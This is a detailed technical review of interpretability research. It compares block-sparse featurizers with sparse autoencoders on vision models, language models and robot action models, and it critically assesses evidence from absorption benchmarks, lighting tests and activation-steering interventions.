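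Fel and colleagues suggest that the second harmonic explains why some families of neurons in InceptionV1 repeat every 180°. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) attributes this repetition to symmetry in what the neurons detect, and describes the curve detectors as ten rotated copies that cover the full 360°. Cammarata and colleagues found curve neurons in two earlier layers with a weak second response 180° from the main one, but the ten curve detectors, which are in a later layer, lack it. Any neuron that repeats every 180° has only even harmonics, whatever it detects, so resembling the second harmonic is weak evidence that it is connected to this block.

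The block may also be incomplete. The variance of the second and third harmonics, relative to the first, is only about half as large in the block as in the raw response. Other blocks could hold the rest, as happened when training split synthetic helices between two blocks.

Testing a block with drawn curves doesn't show what else activates it. For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata and colleagues also hand-labelled more than 800 photographs sampled across the neuron's range of responses. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation, and they attribute the rest to noise and to subtle curves that the labelling missed. A similar test would be useful for the block, because the first four harmonics span at most eight of its 16 dimensions and the others could represent unrelated concepts.

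### Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, under a simulated sun that they moved around each object at 15° to 90° above the horizon. They then ranked the blocks of a Grassmannian BSF with b = 3 by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve objects.

One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the volume of cast shadow. Both were active on every object. As the sun circled, the norm of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true amount of light at every height.

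The best match among thousands of blocks may be a coincidence, because some blocks will follow almost any variable by chance. If a researcher compared 4,096 unrelated blocks with the lighting in ten independent images, the best block would typically reach a correlation of about 0.9. With 120 independent images, ten for each of twelve objects, it would reach only about 0.3. A strong correlation that holds across objects is therefore much less likely to be a coincidence, although real renderings are not fully independent, because nearby sun positions produce similar images.

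Fel and colleagues chose the blocks partly for this agreement, since a block had to follow the lighting across the whole series to rank highly. Choosing blocks on six objects and testing them on the other six would give separate confirmation.

Testing more objects would not rule out explanations that apply to all the renderings. For example, stronger sunlight makes an object look brighter, so the sunlight block might represent brightness instead of illumination. A pale object in weak light can look as bright as a dark one in strong light, so comparing the two would help distinguish these explanations.

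The result also doesn't show that lighting needs a block, because the amount of sunlight is a single number, which one direction could represent. Fel and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder would divide lighting among many atoms, one for each region and intensity, but they do not compare the block with an autoencoder on these images. The sun's position takes two numbers to describe, so recovering both from the position within the block would be stronger evidence for using several dimensions.

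Jerpelea and Ananthram studied DINOv3 and CLIP using rendered images that varied in colour, position, orientation, spatial frequency and shape. They found blocks dedicated to each property. But training had split most features in these models among several blocks, so a block can follow a variable closely and still hold only part of the network's information about it.

### Detecting object classes

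Fel and colleagues compared whole featurizers, rather than selected blocks, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each class, they searched for the block that detects it best.

1. Take the patches on which a block is active, and use logistic regression to find the direction within the block that best separates images of the class from other images.
2. Score each image by its highest reading along that direction among its 196 patches.
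3. Choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, and keep the block with the best result.

Blocks had a higher F1 than single atoms at every k, and their lead grew with b. However, the method fits a new direction inside the block for every class, while an atom has only one fixed direction. A block that covers dogs in general could be the best detector for both beagles and poodles, using a different direction for each. The score therefore measures how much information a block contains about a class, not whether the block is active only for that class.

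Merging unrelated concepts would not necessarily lower a block's score either. If a block holds three concepts along separate axes, the fitted direction can align with whichever axis matches the class. A fairer comparison would score blocks by their norm alone, or let the sparse autoencoder combine b atoms with fitted weights. Even then, at equal k, the blocks would have b times as many active coefficients as the sparse autoencoder.

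Fel and colleagues also trained probes on the entire code. These probes classified images better than probes trained on the raw activations, and did almost as well at labelling regions and estimating depth. This shows that the codes keep useful information, but it doesn't show whether the individual blocks divide that information correctly.

### Smoothness across an image

A concept tied to an object or surface should usually be active over connected parts of an image. To measure this, Fel and colleagues mapped the norms of each image's eight strongest blocks on its 14 × 14 grid of patches. They scaled each map to the same overall magnitude and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With k = 64, the maps were about five times smoother at b = 4 than at b = 1.

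Some of this gain comes from using a norm. Even if the codes were random noise with no spatial pattern, the norm of four coordinates would vary about 1.7 times less between neighbouring patches, relative to its typical value, than the absolute value of a single coordinate.

Grouping can also remove borders. Suppose one atom is active on a dog's head and another on its back. Each atom's map has an edge where the two parts meet, but the map of their joint norm may not. This is desirable if the atoms belong to one concept. But grouping a dog atom with a grass atom would also remove the border between the dog and the grass, making the map smoother even though the group is wrong. Measuring random groups of four atoms would show how much of the fivefold difference depends on finding the right groups.

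### Training blocks with object outlines

In all these tests, the featurizer learned its blocks without labels, and researchers compared the blocks with known variables afterwards. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) instead use labels during training to help gather each concept in one block. The splitting that Jerpelea and Ananthram found prompted this approach.

The method keeps the Vanilla BSF architecture and adds object outlines from COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. Training on DINOv3 activations has three stages.

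1. **Starting directions.** For each of 75 object categories, find the patches that the object mostly covers. Use the 12 strongest directions in their activations to initialize one block, and initialize the remaining blocks at random.
2. **Warm-up.** Train on reconstruction alone. Then choose the block that best reconstructs each category and the block that best locates it, which may be different blocks.
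3. **Guidance.** Continue training with two extra losses. One rewards the reconstructing block for reproducing the difference between the object and its surroundings. The other rewards the locating block for having a larger norm on the object than elsewhere.

The finished featurizer does not need outlines to process new images. To evaluate it, let $\delta x$ be the average activation on an object minus the average on patches without that category, and let $\delta r$ be the same difference in one block's contribution. Chang and Krutsylo define

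$$\text{Capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \delta x - \delta r\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta x\rVert^2},$$

with the sums running over the objects in a category. They also compute a location score, the average precision, which is high when patches on the object have larger norms than other patches. With 4,096 blocks, b = 12 and k = 32, the results on test images were as follows.

| Training | Capture | Location score | Variance explained |
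|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| Starting directions only | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Starting directions and guidance | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly improved location, while the extra losses nearly doubled Capture. In a separate comparison with 1,024 blocks, a randomly initialized BSF with the extra losses came within a point of the full method on Capture but scored 11 points lower on location.

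Guidance also made the results more consistent. Across three runs of the Vanilla BSF, the location score for broccoli averaged 58.5% with a standard deviation of 49.9 points, so one run must have scored below 4%. With guidance, the score was 89.5% and varied by 0.2 points.

The gain in Capture shows that training can concentrate more object information in one block, though it lowered explained variance by about 3.5 points. The gain doesn't show that DINOv3 itself represents each category as one concept, because the extra loss optimizes almost the same quantity that Capture measures. Even with guidance, a 12-dimensional block reproduced less than half of the difference between an object and its surroundings. Some of the rest may belong to concepts that several categories share, such as fur or wheels.

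Chang and Krutsylo also tested whether blocks have a recognizable meaning, using featurizers with only 75 blocks. They showed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pairs of patches on which a block was strongly active, without revealing the training method. The model judged whether each pair shared something specific, such as an object type, part or material. It found a shared meaning in 93% of pairs for guided blocks and 60% for Vanilla blocks. SLiCS, another method that learns a group of directions for each labelled category, scored 83%. Scores from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were lower overall, but guided blocks still scored highest.

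The 60% probably understates how coherent blocks are in a larger Vanilla BSF. This one has only 75 blocks for everything DINOv3 represents, and 32 of them are active on every patch, so an unguided featurizer almost has to merge concepts.

Categories left out of the guidance provide a more independent test. Chang and Krutsylo guided training with about half the categories, then used separate labelled images to choose one block for each remaining category. Objects from the remaining categories could still appear in the training images, but without labels. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the chosen block detected its category in 66% of the images containing it, compared with 59% for a BSF with the same extra losses but random starting directions, and 57% for the Vanilla BSF. Guidance on some categories thus modestly improved the detection of others, but it hardly helped to locate them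 within the image. The location score was 22.9%, compared with 22.2% for the BSF with random starting directions.

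## Comparisons with sparse autoencoders in language models

The checks against lighting, curves and object classes all used vision models. In the most detailed comparison between blocks and single directions for text, Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA, their version of a BSF, against three kinds of sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. SASA kept related words together in fewer units but reconstructed activations less accurately.

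### The GPT-2 comparison

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small as it processed 300 million tokens of web text. They trained each featurizer with three random seeds. Every featurizer had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coefficients per token. SASA's directions were grouped into 4,096 blocks with b = 6, of which 20 were active per token. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so some tokens get more active atoms than others.

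The training conditions were similar, but SASA used normalized activations and learning-rate warmup, and the other methods used neither.

| Measure | Better if | SASA | Best sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean | lower | 11.3% | 21.7% (TopK) |
| First-letter absorption, full | lower | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Family absorption, mean | lower | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
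| Family absorption, full | lower | 10.9% | 25.0% (TopK) |
| Member prediction | higher | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Cross-entropy score | higher | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Explanation score | higher | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption occurs when the atom that normally represents a concept stays off because other atoms represent the concept instead. For example, an autoencoder might have one atom for words that start with L and another for lions. If the lion atom also encodes the first letter, the L atom may be off at the word "lion", and anyone using the L atom to find words that start with L would miss it.

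The first-letter benchmark measures this for each letter in three steps.

1. Train a linear probe on the activations to find a direction $p$ that indicates the letter.
2. Choose the few coordinates of the code that best predict the letter. These are the main coordinates, and each additional one must raise the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Find words where the main coordinates account for too little of the activation's position along $p$, and measure how much other coordinates contribute instead.

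Mean absorption is the average of these contributions. Full absorption is the share of words for which every main coordinate is off and one other coordinate accounts for at least 40% of the activation's position along $p$.

In this benchmark, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA coordinate separately, as if it were an atom. This compares units of the same size, but it can understate full absorption for blocks. An atom is on only if its own score is high enough, whereas a block's coordinates switch on together. A main coordinate with a tiny positive value therefore counts as on, even if the block was selected because of its other five coordinates.

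Results at other settings fit this explanation. Across three dictionary sizes and three activity budgets, SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of nine settings but the lowest mean absorption in only four. Its lead in mean absorption was largest in the setting shown in the table. With the same dictionary size but only 60 active coefficients, BatchTopK had lower mean absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%) and lower full absorption (14.8% against 16.3%).

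Dalili and Mahdavi also applied the idea to ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Here the probe detects the family, such as weekdays in general, and the unit is one atom or one whole block. An autoencoder with one atom per weekday could still do well if the selection step chose all seven atoms as main units.

SASA had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine settings, although one was nearly a tie (58.1% against 58.6%). But a block can use six directions to represent a family, while an atom has one. SASA also had 20 active units per token instead of 120, so fewer other units could absorb a concept.

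### Larger blocks or fewer active units?

Blocks with b = 2 had nearly twice the mean family absorption of blocks with b = 6, but their mean first-letter absorption was only slightly higher, at 13.9%. Dalili and Mahdavi kept the number of active coefficients at 120, so reducing the block size also raised the number of active blocks from 20 to 60.

Their results for a smaller dictionary of 12,288 directions make it possible to separate the two. All the featurizers below had 30 active units per token.

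| Featurizer | Active coefficients | Mean family absorption | Cross-entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 30 | 26.5% | 98.7% |
| BatchTopK | 30 | 37.3% | 98.8% |
| TopK | 30 | 46.8% | 98.7% |
| SASA, b = 2 | 60 | 29.2% | 98.2% |
| SASA, b = 4 | 120 | 36.0% | 98.8% |
| SASA, b = 8 | 240 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

With the same number of active units, blocks had no consistent advantage, and the largest blocks had the highest absorption. With 15 active blocks, absorption also showed no steady trend with block size. It was 19.3% for b = 2, 28.1% for b = 4 and 5.1% for b = 8. The number of active units had a clearer effect. For b = 6, absorption rose from 5.5% with 10 active blocks to 36.6% with 40. This resembles the synthetic tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram, in which activating too many blocks caused every shape to split.

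Much of SASA's lead in family absorption may therefore come from activating fewer units. In this smaller dictionary, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 30 active atoms nearly matched SASA with 20 active blocks of six. Family absorption was 26.5% for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 25.5% for SASA, and their cross-entropy scores were 98.7% and 98.5%. The Matryoshka result had a standard deviation of 13 points across seeds, so the comparison is only approximate.

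### Which member of the family is present?

A block should also distinguish the members of a family, such as the days of the week, by their positions within the block. To test this, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block that best detected each family and trained a linear classifier to identify the member from the block's six coordinates. For the sparse autoencoders, they used up to six atoms. SASA's average accuracy over the ten families was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK. Allowing up to 24 coordinates raised the two scores to 94.8% and 86.7%.

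The rule for selecting units favours blocks, because a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. An atom for Tuesday is active on about a seventh of weekday examples, so it would not qualify, although seven such atoms, one for each day, would together identify the day almost perfectly. When an autoencoder tiles a family in this way, the rule excludes the atoms that best distinguish the family's members.

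In the smaller dictionary, with 30 active coefficients, raising the limit from six atoms to 24 left the scores of all three autoencoders unchanged. This suggests that six or fewer atoms usually qualified, so the classifiers for the autoencoders often had less information than the limit allowed. The test shows that a block that detects a family usually identifies the member too, which saves a researcher from finding and combining several atoms. It doesn't show that the autoencoders lack the information needed to identify the member.

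### Costs in reconstruction and explanation

The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when it runs on reconstructed activations. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as with the original activations, and 0% means it predicts as poorly as with all the activations at that layer set to zero. Because zeroing the layer makes predictions so poor, small differences near the top of the scale matter. SASA fell 1.3 percentage points short of 100%, about four times BatchTopK's shortfall of 0.3 points.

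Choosing coefficients in groups of six is more restrictive than choosing them individually, so some loss is expected. In the smaller dictionary, SASA needed 240 active coefficients to reach the 99.3% that BatchTopK reached with 60. At that setting, SASA's member-prediction accuracy with six coordinates was 68.0%, compared with 66.1% for a TopK autoencoder with 60 active atoms and a similar cross-entropy score. With up to 24 coordinates, SASA reached 87.6% and the TopK autoencoder 67.8%. Blocks keep some advantage at similar reconstruction quality, but its size depends heavily on how many coordinates the classifier may use.

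The explanation score comes from AutoInterp, a test in which a language model reads passages that activate a unit and describes what they share. It then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the unit. In tests of 1,000 units from each featurizer, the three autoencoders scored between 86.3% and 88.4%, and SASA scored 83.2%.

For a block, the test uses only the size of its contribution to determine whether it is active. The description gets no credit for explaining positions within the block, which are the main thing a block adds. It also has to cover everything the block responds to. AutoInterp described one GPT-2 block as representing titles and awards in sports, but the block's codes form three clusters: championships, awards, and the sports themselves. Blocks that represent a broad but coherent concept and blocks that merge unrelated concepts can both score lower for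 this reason, so the lower score doesn't show which kind is more common.

Each block and each atom was active on about one token in 205 on average, so activation frequency doesn't explain why blocks were harder to describe. A more informative test would require the description to predict both whether a block is active and which passages lie near each other within it.

### The block for time

Block 1473 in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each type of word occupies its own region within the block. Dalili and Mahdavi present it as an example of a block that represents related concepts together while keeping them distinct.

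The block could represent a single concept, time, with the type of word as one thing that varies. Or it could hold several concepts that share the block because a single word rarely names both a day and a year. A weekday circle, a month circle and a simple curve for years each need two dimensions, so together they could fill the block's six dimensions exactly. By the criterion of Engels and colleagues, this arrangement would be a mixture, not an irreducible feature.

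Separate regions in a plot could appear whether the block represents several concepts or one shared concept. A better test would be to look for a direction within the block along which days vary while months, years and seasons stay near zero. If each type of word had its own such directions, that would suggest that the block represents several concepts. If the same directions distinguished days from one another and months from one another, the case for a shared concept would be stronger.

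The evidence that the block contains a calendar circle is also weak. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a projection that places the average codes of the 12 months as close as possible to equal steps around a circle. With six coordinates and only 12 points, this fit would explain about half the variation even if the points were random. Each season in the plot is the average of its months, so the plot doesn't show where the block places the words "winter" or "summer".

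The search also favoured a block that responds to many types of time words, because Dalili and Mahdavi ranked blocks by how well their norms separated a list of time words of all types from other words. But the five passages that activate the block most strongly are all news-style text with a weekday after "on", such as "on Tuesday". The block may therefore be more specialized than the plots suggest and respond more weakly to other time words.

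### Results on Mistral-7B

The comparison on Mistral-7B is less controlled. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with 4,096 blocks of eight dimensions, ten of them active on a typical token, and compared it with the sparse autoencoder that Engels and colleagues trained in 2024. SASA had lower mean first-letter absorption (25.9% against 66.1%) and lower full absorption (4.4% against 17.0%). It also reconstructed better, with a cross-entropy score of 95.1% against 94.1%.

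The older autoencoder differs from SASA in other ways besides using single directions. It has twice as many directions, averages 285 active coefficients instead of 80, and uses an L1 penalty, which theory suggests encourages fragmentation. A TopK or Matryoshka autoencoder trained under the same conditions as SASA would be a better baseline.

The representation of months in Mistral-7B shows that blocks reduce fragmentation but don't remove it. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 atoms and eight blocks that responded to month names and rarely to other words. The 12 atoms that contributed most to the circle of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 atoms' activity, whereas two blocks accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' activity. In the main block, the average codes of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

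### Regions as an alternative to blocks

Shafran and colleagues tested mixtures of factor analyzers on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. These mixtures assign each activation to a region instead of adding up separate concepts.

For 50 activations per method, they measured the share of each reconstruction that comes from interpretable parts, weighting each part by its length. The mixtures scored 0.96 and published sparse autoencoders scored 0.29, but the two methods were judged by different standards. An autoencoder's atom counted as interpretable if its existing description related to the text. For a mixture, annotators judged whether the activation's position within a region placed it among similar examples. A mixture also has only two parts to judge, the region's centre and the position relative to it, while an autoencoder may have dozens of active atoms.

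Mixtures also split some concepts across several units. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour had the same theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%.

Two benchmarks tested whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that determines an answer. On the first, which concerns facts about places, mixtures scored 60–86% and sparse autoencoders 56–72%. On the second, which concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, mixtures scored 80.2% on Gemma and 70.5% on Llama, compared with 64.9% and 65.6% for the autoencoders. Principal components scored higher than both on Llama, at 74.3%. Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures on the benchmarks' own training examples and took the autoencoder scores from earlier work, which may have given the mixtures an advantage.

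Shafran and colleagues tested on Gemma how much the regions and the directions within them each contribute. When they limited the method to the regions' centres, its scores on facts about places hardly changed, but its score on multiple-choice questions fell from 80% to 39%. Knowing the region is therefore enough for some variables, while others depend on position within it.

Moving activations towards a region's centre can also steer text. On Gemma, this method's median score for producing fluent text on the intended topic was roughly twice that of sparse autoencoders. Prompting the model to discuss the topic worked better than either method.

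Shafran and colleagues did not test a BSF, so their results don't show whether mixtures or BSFs work better on text. Synthetic results are a poor substitute, because the mixture scored far below an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the manifold benchmark, whose data are sums of concepts, yet outperformed autoencoders on most of these language tasks. Fel and colleagues compared SMixAE with BSFs only on synthetic shapes, not on text. Francel had already reported that SMixAE fails on the synthetic task.

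### Is block sparsity the right assumption for text?

Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language or video would be a mismatch, just as using single directions is a mismatch for curved concepts. They argue more generally that a featurizer should follow the structure of the representation, and that hierarchical, overlapping or time-dependent concepts need something other than separate blocks. In their post on vision models, they also expect other domains to need their own variants. They did not test BSFs on a language model.

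The gains that Dalili and Mahdavi report are compatible with this view. Blocks can do better than single atoms on some measures, but both methods process each token's activation separately. If much of the structure of text lies in how a representation develops over a sentence, neither would capture it. One way to test this is to compare SASA with a version that has the same number of active coefficients but whose blocks can carry information from one token to the next.

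BSFs may also have difficulty with hierarchy, because they have no built-in way to represent that weekdays, for example, are a kind of time expression. A BSF can use one block for all time expressions, separate blocks for each type, or both, and training for reconstruction may not produce the arrangement that makes most sense to a person. Matryoshka autoencoders address a similar problem for single directions by learning broader features first. This may help explain why they had the lowest family absorption of the three autoencoders in most settings with 30 or 60 active atoms.

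Grouping atoms after training is also a serious alternative on text. Goodfire, the company behind the original BSF work, has tried it on Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders in the GPT-2 comparison had no grouping step. On synthetic data with independent shapes, grouping closed most of the gap between an autoencoder and a BSF, so it could also reduce SASA's lead on GPT-2.

The largest language models in these comparisons have seven or eight billion parameters. A BSF was also trained on the similarly sized Qwen3-8B, but most of the BSF's blocks were dead by the end of training, so it provides little evidence about how well blocks suit text. A stronger test would train BSFs, Matryoshka autoencoders, grouped atoms and mixtures on the same activations from a larger model, and compare them at equal reconstruction quality.

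## Interventions on blocks in image generators, language models and robots

A block can correlate closely with a concept even if the network never uses the information in the block. An intervention tests whether the network uses it by editing the block's contribution while keeping the input fixed, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

Researchers can test two claims by intervening on a block. The presence claim is that adding or removing the block's contribution changes the network's behaviour as adding or removing the concept would. If this holds for a weekday block, a model should stop naming days when the block is removed. The position claim is that moving the code within an active block changes behaviour as the block's geometry predicts. If this holds, turning the code from Monday's angle to Thursday's should make the model name Thursday instead. The presence claim can also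 hold for a single direction, so the position claim is the better test of whether a concept needs a block.

### Removing and adding months in Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the presence claim on Mistral-7B with eight-dimensional SASA blocks. They chose the block whose norm best separated month names from other words, and another for weekdays. Each prompt was a sentence containing one of these names, followed by the same sentence cut off just before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They removed the part of the layer 8 activation at "Monday" that lay in the weekday block's subspace, then measured the total probability of all the weekday names as the next word. They did the same for months.

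| Part removed | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector as long as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The third row shows why interventions are needed. The next-best block was the second-best detector of months among 4,096, yet removing it hardly mattered.

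Removing the selected block took away only part of the model's information about the name. In similar prompts with an unrelated noun in place of the name, month names had a probability of 5.6% and weekday names 5.0%. Removing the block moved the probabilities a little over halfway to these levels. Other blocks may hold the rest of the information, and layers before the edit may already have copied some of it to the positions of later words.

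Dalili and Mahdavi's two random controls, one matched for dimension and the other for length, are weaker than they look. A random eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average only 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. The random vector probably points in a direction that has little effect on the network. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which uses random vectors of matched length to test steering between languages, notes that such vectors are nearly perpendicular to the direction under test. A stronger control would remove an eight-dimensional subspace that contains as much of the activation as the month block does.

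Their experiments on adding a block have better controls. They averaged the block's contributions at month names to get one vector, then added it at an unrelated noun in new sentences. This raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 34.6%, or to 78.7% when the vector was added at double strength. With vectors from the two control blocks, scaled to the same length, the probability reached only 7.2% at double strength. For weekdays, it reached 80.1% with the selected block and at most 11.3% with the controls.

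Dalili and Mahdavi also added the month vector to sentences that call for a weekday, such as "The meeting is on", and the probability of month names rose from 0.6% to 56.8%.

These results are good evidence for the presence claim, but they don't test the position claim. The experiment measures the total for all months, which would stay the same if an edit turned March into August. The added vector is also an average over months, so it is a single direction, and a sparse autoencoder, which Dalili and Mahdavi did not include in this experiment, might contain an atom that works as well. To test the position claim, they could replace the block's code at "March" with its typical code for August and measure the probability of August separately.

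### When several blocks share a concept

Jerpelea and Ananthram removed and added blocks in the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, using labelled photographs from ImageNet. They report that the blocks affect the features they represent. But most features were split among several blocks, as on their synthetic data, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect. They give no numbers for how many blocks they had to remove for a typical feature or how large the effects were.

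*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a language model's personas, explains why splitting causes this problem. If several units hold the same information, removing one leaves the others in place, so the test underestimates the concept's importance. The study adds a feature's direction instead of removing it, because an added signal works even when other units carry the same information. This may partly explain why adding a block to Mistral-7B had a more complete effect than removing one. However, a strong addition can push activations outside the range the network normally produces.

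Removing many blocks together deletes more of the activation, so the output may change just because the network is damaged. Removing the same number of unrelated blocks with similar norms would show how much of the change is due to damage.

### Moving within a block in an image generator

Fel and colleagues looked at the position claim in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in steps. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with b = 16 on its activations and found a block for pretzels. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel and ran four steps of generation with the block's code held at a value taken from codes the block had produced on its own. Different values gave pretzels with different twists and braids.

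In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues used a Kohonen map to cover a block's codes systematically. The map is a two-dimensional grid whose nodes each have a position in the block's 16-dimensional space. The fitting algorithm takes one observed code at a time, finds the nearest node, and moves that node and its neighbours on the grid towards the code. The grid gradually bends to follow the cloud of codes, and neighbouring nodes end up with similar positions. The researchers then generated one image per node for blocks representing hats, men and coffee.

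In the Goodfire post about this work, Fel and colleagues write that the images change smoothly across the grid. The hats vary in brim angle and crown shape, and the cups of coffee vary in milk pattern and spoon position. Neighbouring images resemble each other, but the axes of the grid have no meaning of their own.

The main text of *Structuring Sparsity* presents these results as images, without a quantitative comparison. The smooth changes are weak evidence for the position claim, because neighbouring nodes on the map have similar codes by design, and similar codes usually produce similar images. A block that had merged several concepts could also produce a smooth grid. The images also remain hats or pretzels partly because the prompt specifies them. A stricter test would insert the code from a braided pretzel into generations that start from different noise, and count how many of the resulting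 pretzels are braided.

Fel and colleagues argue that an arbitrary direction could take SDXL away from natural images, whereas movement through the dense parts of a block does not. They also say that the separate directions of a sparse autoencoder can't follow the curved cloud of codes. They support neither argument with a measured comparison, though one is possible. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) steered 296 source images towards new prompts and measured how much better each result matched its prompt. It compared methods at equal visual distance from the source image, so that a method could not score higher just by changing the image more. The featurizers it tested did not clearly differ on this measure, so a similar test of blocks might not favour them either.

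An activation can stay within a block and still be unrealistic. On the idealised weekday circle, Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them has a norm of only 0.22. That point lies in the block's plane but far from any real weekday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which did not use blocks, found that steering a language model along the fitted curve between two weekdays kept its outputs close to natural ones, while steering in a straight line did not. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same difference when steering a model towards number distributions with different averages.

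The difference between routes depends on how strongly the manifold curves. On synthetic surfaces in *Curveball Steering* (2026), straight-line steering failed only when the curvature was high, and it got worse with stronger steering. The same comparison within a single block would test the position claim much more directly than a grid of images.

### The robot study

The most extensive interventions on blocks come from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, by Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (October 2026). It studies three vision-language-action models, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements.

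Swann and colleagues trained each featurizer on about 50 million activations from one layer of one model. The BSFs had b = 3 with 21 active blocks, and the sparse autoencoders were BSFs with b = 1 and 63 active atoms. Both had the same total number of directions and the same training procedure, which makes the comparison fairer than the one on Mistral-7B. The atoms could have negative coefficients, as in the baseline of Fel and colleagues.

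They also trained some featurizers to be most accurate where errors affect the robot's actions. Ordinary training treats errors of a given size alike, even though the model may ignore some directions and depend heavily on others. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, the Fisher-weighted loss is

$$e\left(\frac{F}{\bar\lambda} + \delta I\right)e^\top.$$

The matrix $F$ measures how strongly a small change in each direction affects the probabilities of the model's actions. Swann and colleagues estimated it from gradients on 2,000 recorded episodes. Dividing $F$ by its average eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$ fixes the overall scale, and the term with $\delta = 0.25$ still penalizes errors along directions that have no effect. The weight on an error is 4.25 along a direction with four times the average effect and 0.25 along a direction with none.

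### Redirecting a predicted reach

In the open-loop tests, MolmoAct2 predicted a short sequence of movements from a fixed scene, and the robot did not carry them out. The model received an instruction to reach for one object, such as a banana, and Swann and colleagues searched for edits that would redirect the reach to another, such as an apple. They edited three places:

- the word for the object in layer 3, which determines what the model looks for;
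- 63 image patches in layer 7, which determine where it perceives the objects;
- the token from which it reads out the action in layer 23, which determines where the arm should go.

For each place, they ranked the blocks or atoms by how much their activity differed between the two conditions. They added units to the edit until it had at least 75% of the effect of replacing the full activation, and then dropped any that it could do without. They tested the remaining set on conditions they had not used in the search. The measure was

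$$R = 100\,\frac{\langle \Delta_{\text{edit}}, \Delta_{\text{full}}\rangle}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{full}}\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ are the shifts in the endpoint of the reach after the edit and after full replacement. The measure ignores sideways errors. If full replacement moves the endpoint 20 cm to the left, an edit that moves it 20 cm to the left and 10 cm up still scores 100%.

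The searches succeeded in all 52 scenes, except that Fisher-weighted blocks failed in two for edits at the word. At the action token, a single block scored 99.7%, and a single atom did about as well. At the word, ordinary BSFs needed fewer units than the autoencoder and transferred slightly better.

The image patches gave mixed results. BSFs needed about 16 to 20 blocks and the autoencoder needed 36 atoms, but the atoms transferred better to the test conditions. Using blocks left fewer units to inspect, but the edits were larger because each block contains three directions, for a total of about 48 to 60 compared with the autoencoder's 36. Fisher weighting had no clear advantage for steering either.

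### Redirecting a moving robot

In the closed-loop tests, the robot acted on its predictions and responded to the results. Swann and colleagues asked it to put one object in a basket and used a fixed edit to the object's name to redirect it to another. They had selected the blocks and atoms on a simpler task without a basket. They changed the positions of the objects and the basket in every trial, and ran 60 trials per featurizer, ten in each direction for each of three pairs of objects.

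| Outcome | Sparse autoencoder | BSF |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the new object | 53 (88.3%) | 60 (100%) |
| Grasped it | 50 (83.3%) | 58 (96.7%) |
| Put it in the basket | 45 (75.0%) | 56 (93.3%) |

The BSF edits used an average of 2.3 blocks, and the autoencoder edits used an average of 2.5 atoms. The robot completed more trials with the BSF edits in all six directions, although redirection from the towel to the mouse accounted for four of the 11 extra successes. All four BSF failures and eight of the 15 autoencoder failures occurred after the robot had moved toward the right object, and some of these may be ordinary handling errors.

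The robot went to the new object 60 times out of 60, which is strong evidence that the edited blocks influence its choice of object. Swann and colleagues report no random-subspace control for steering, but an edit that only erased the instruction would be unlikely to produce this result. The blocks' advantage over atoms is less certain, because 2.3 blocks contain about seven directions, and an autoencoder edit with seven atoms might work as well.

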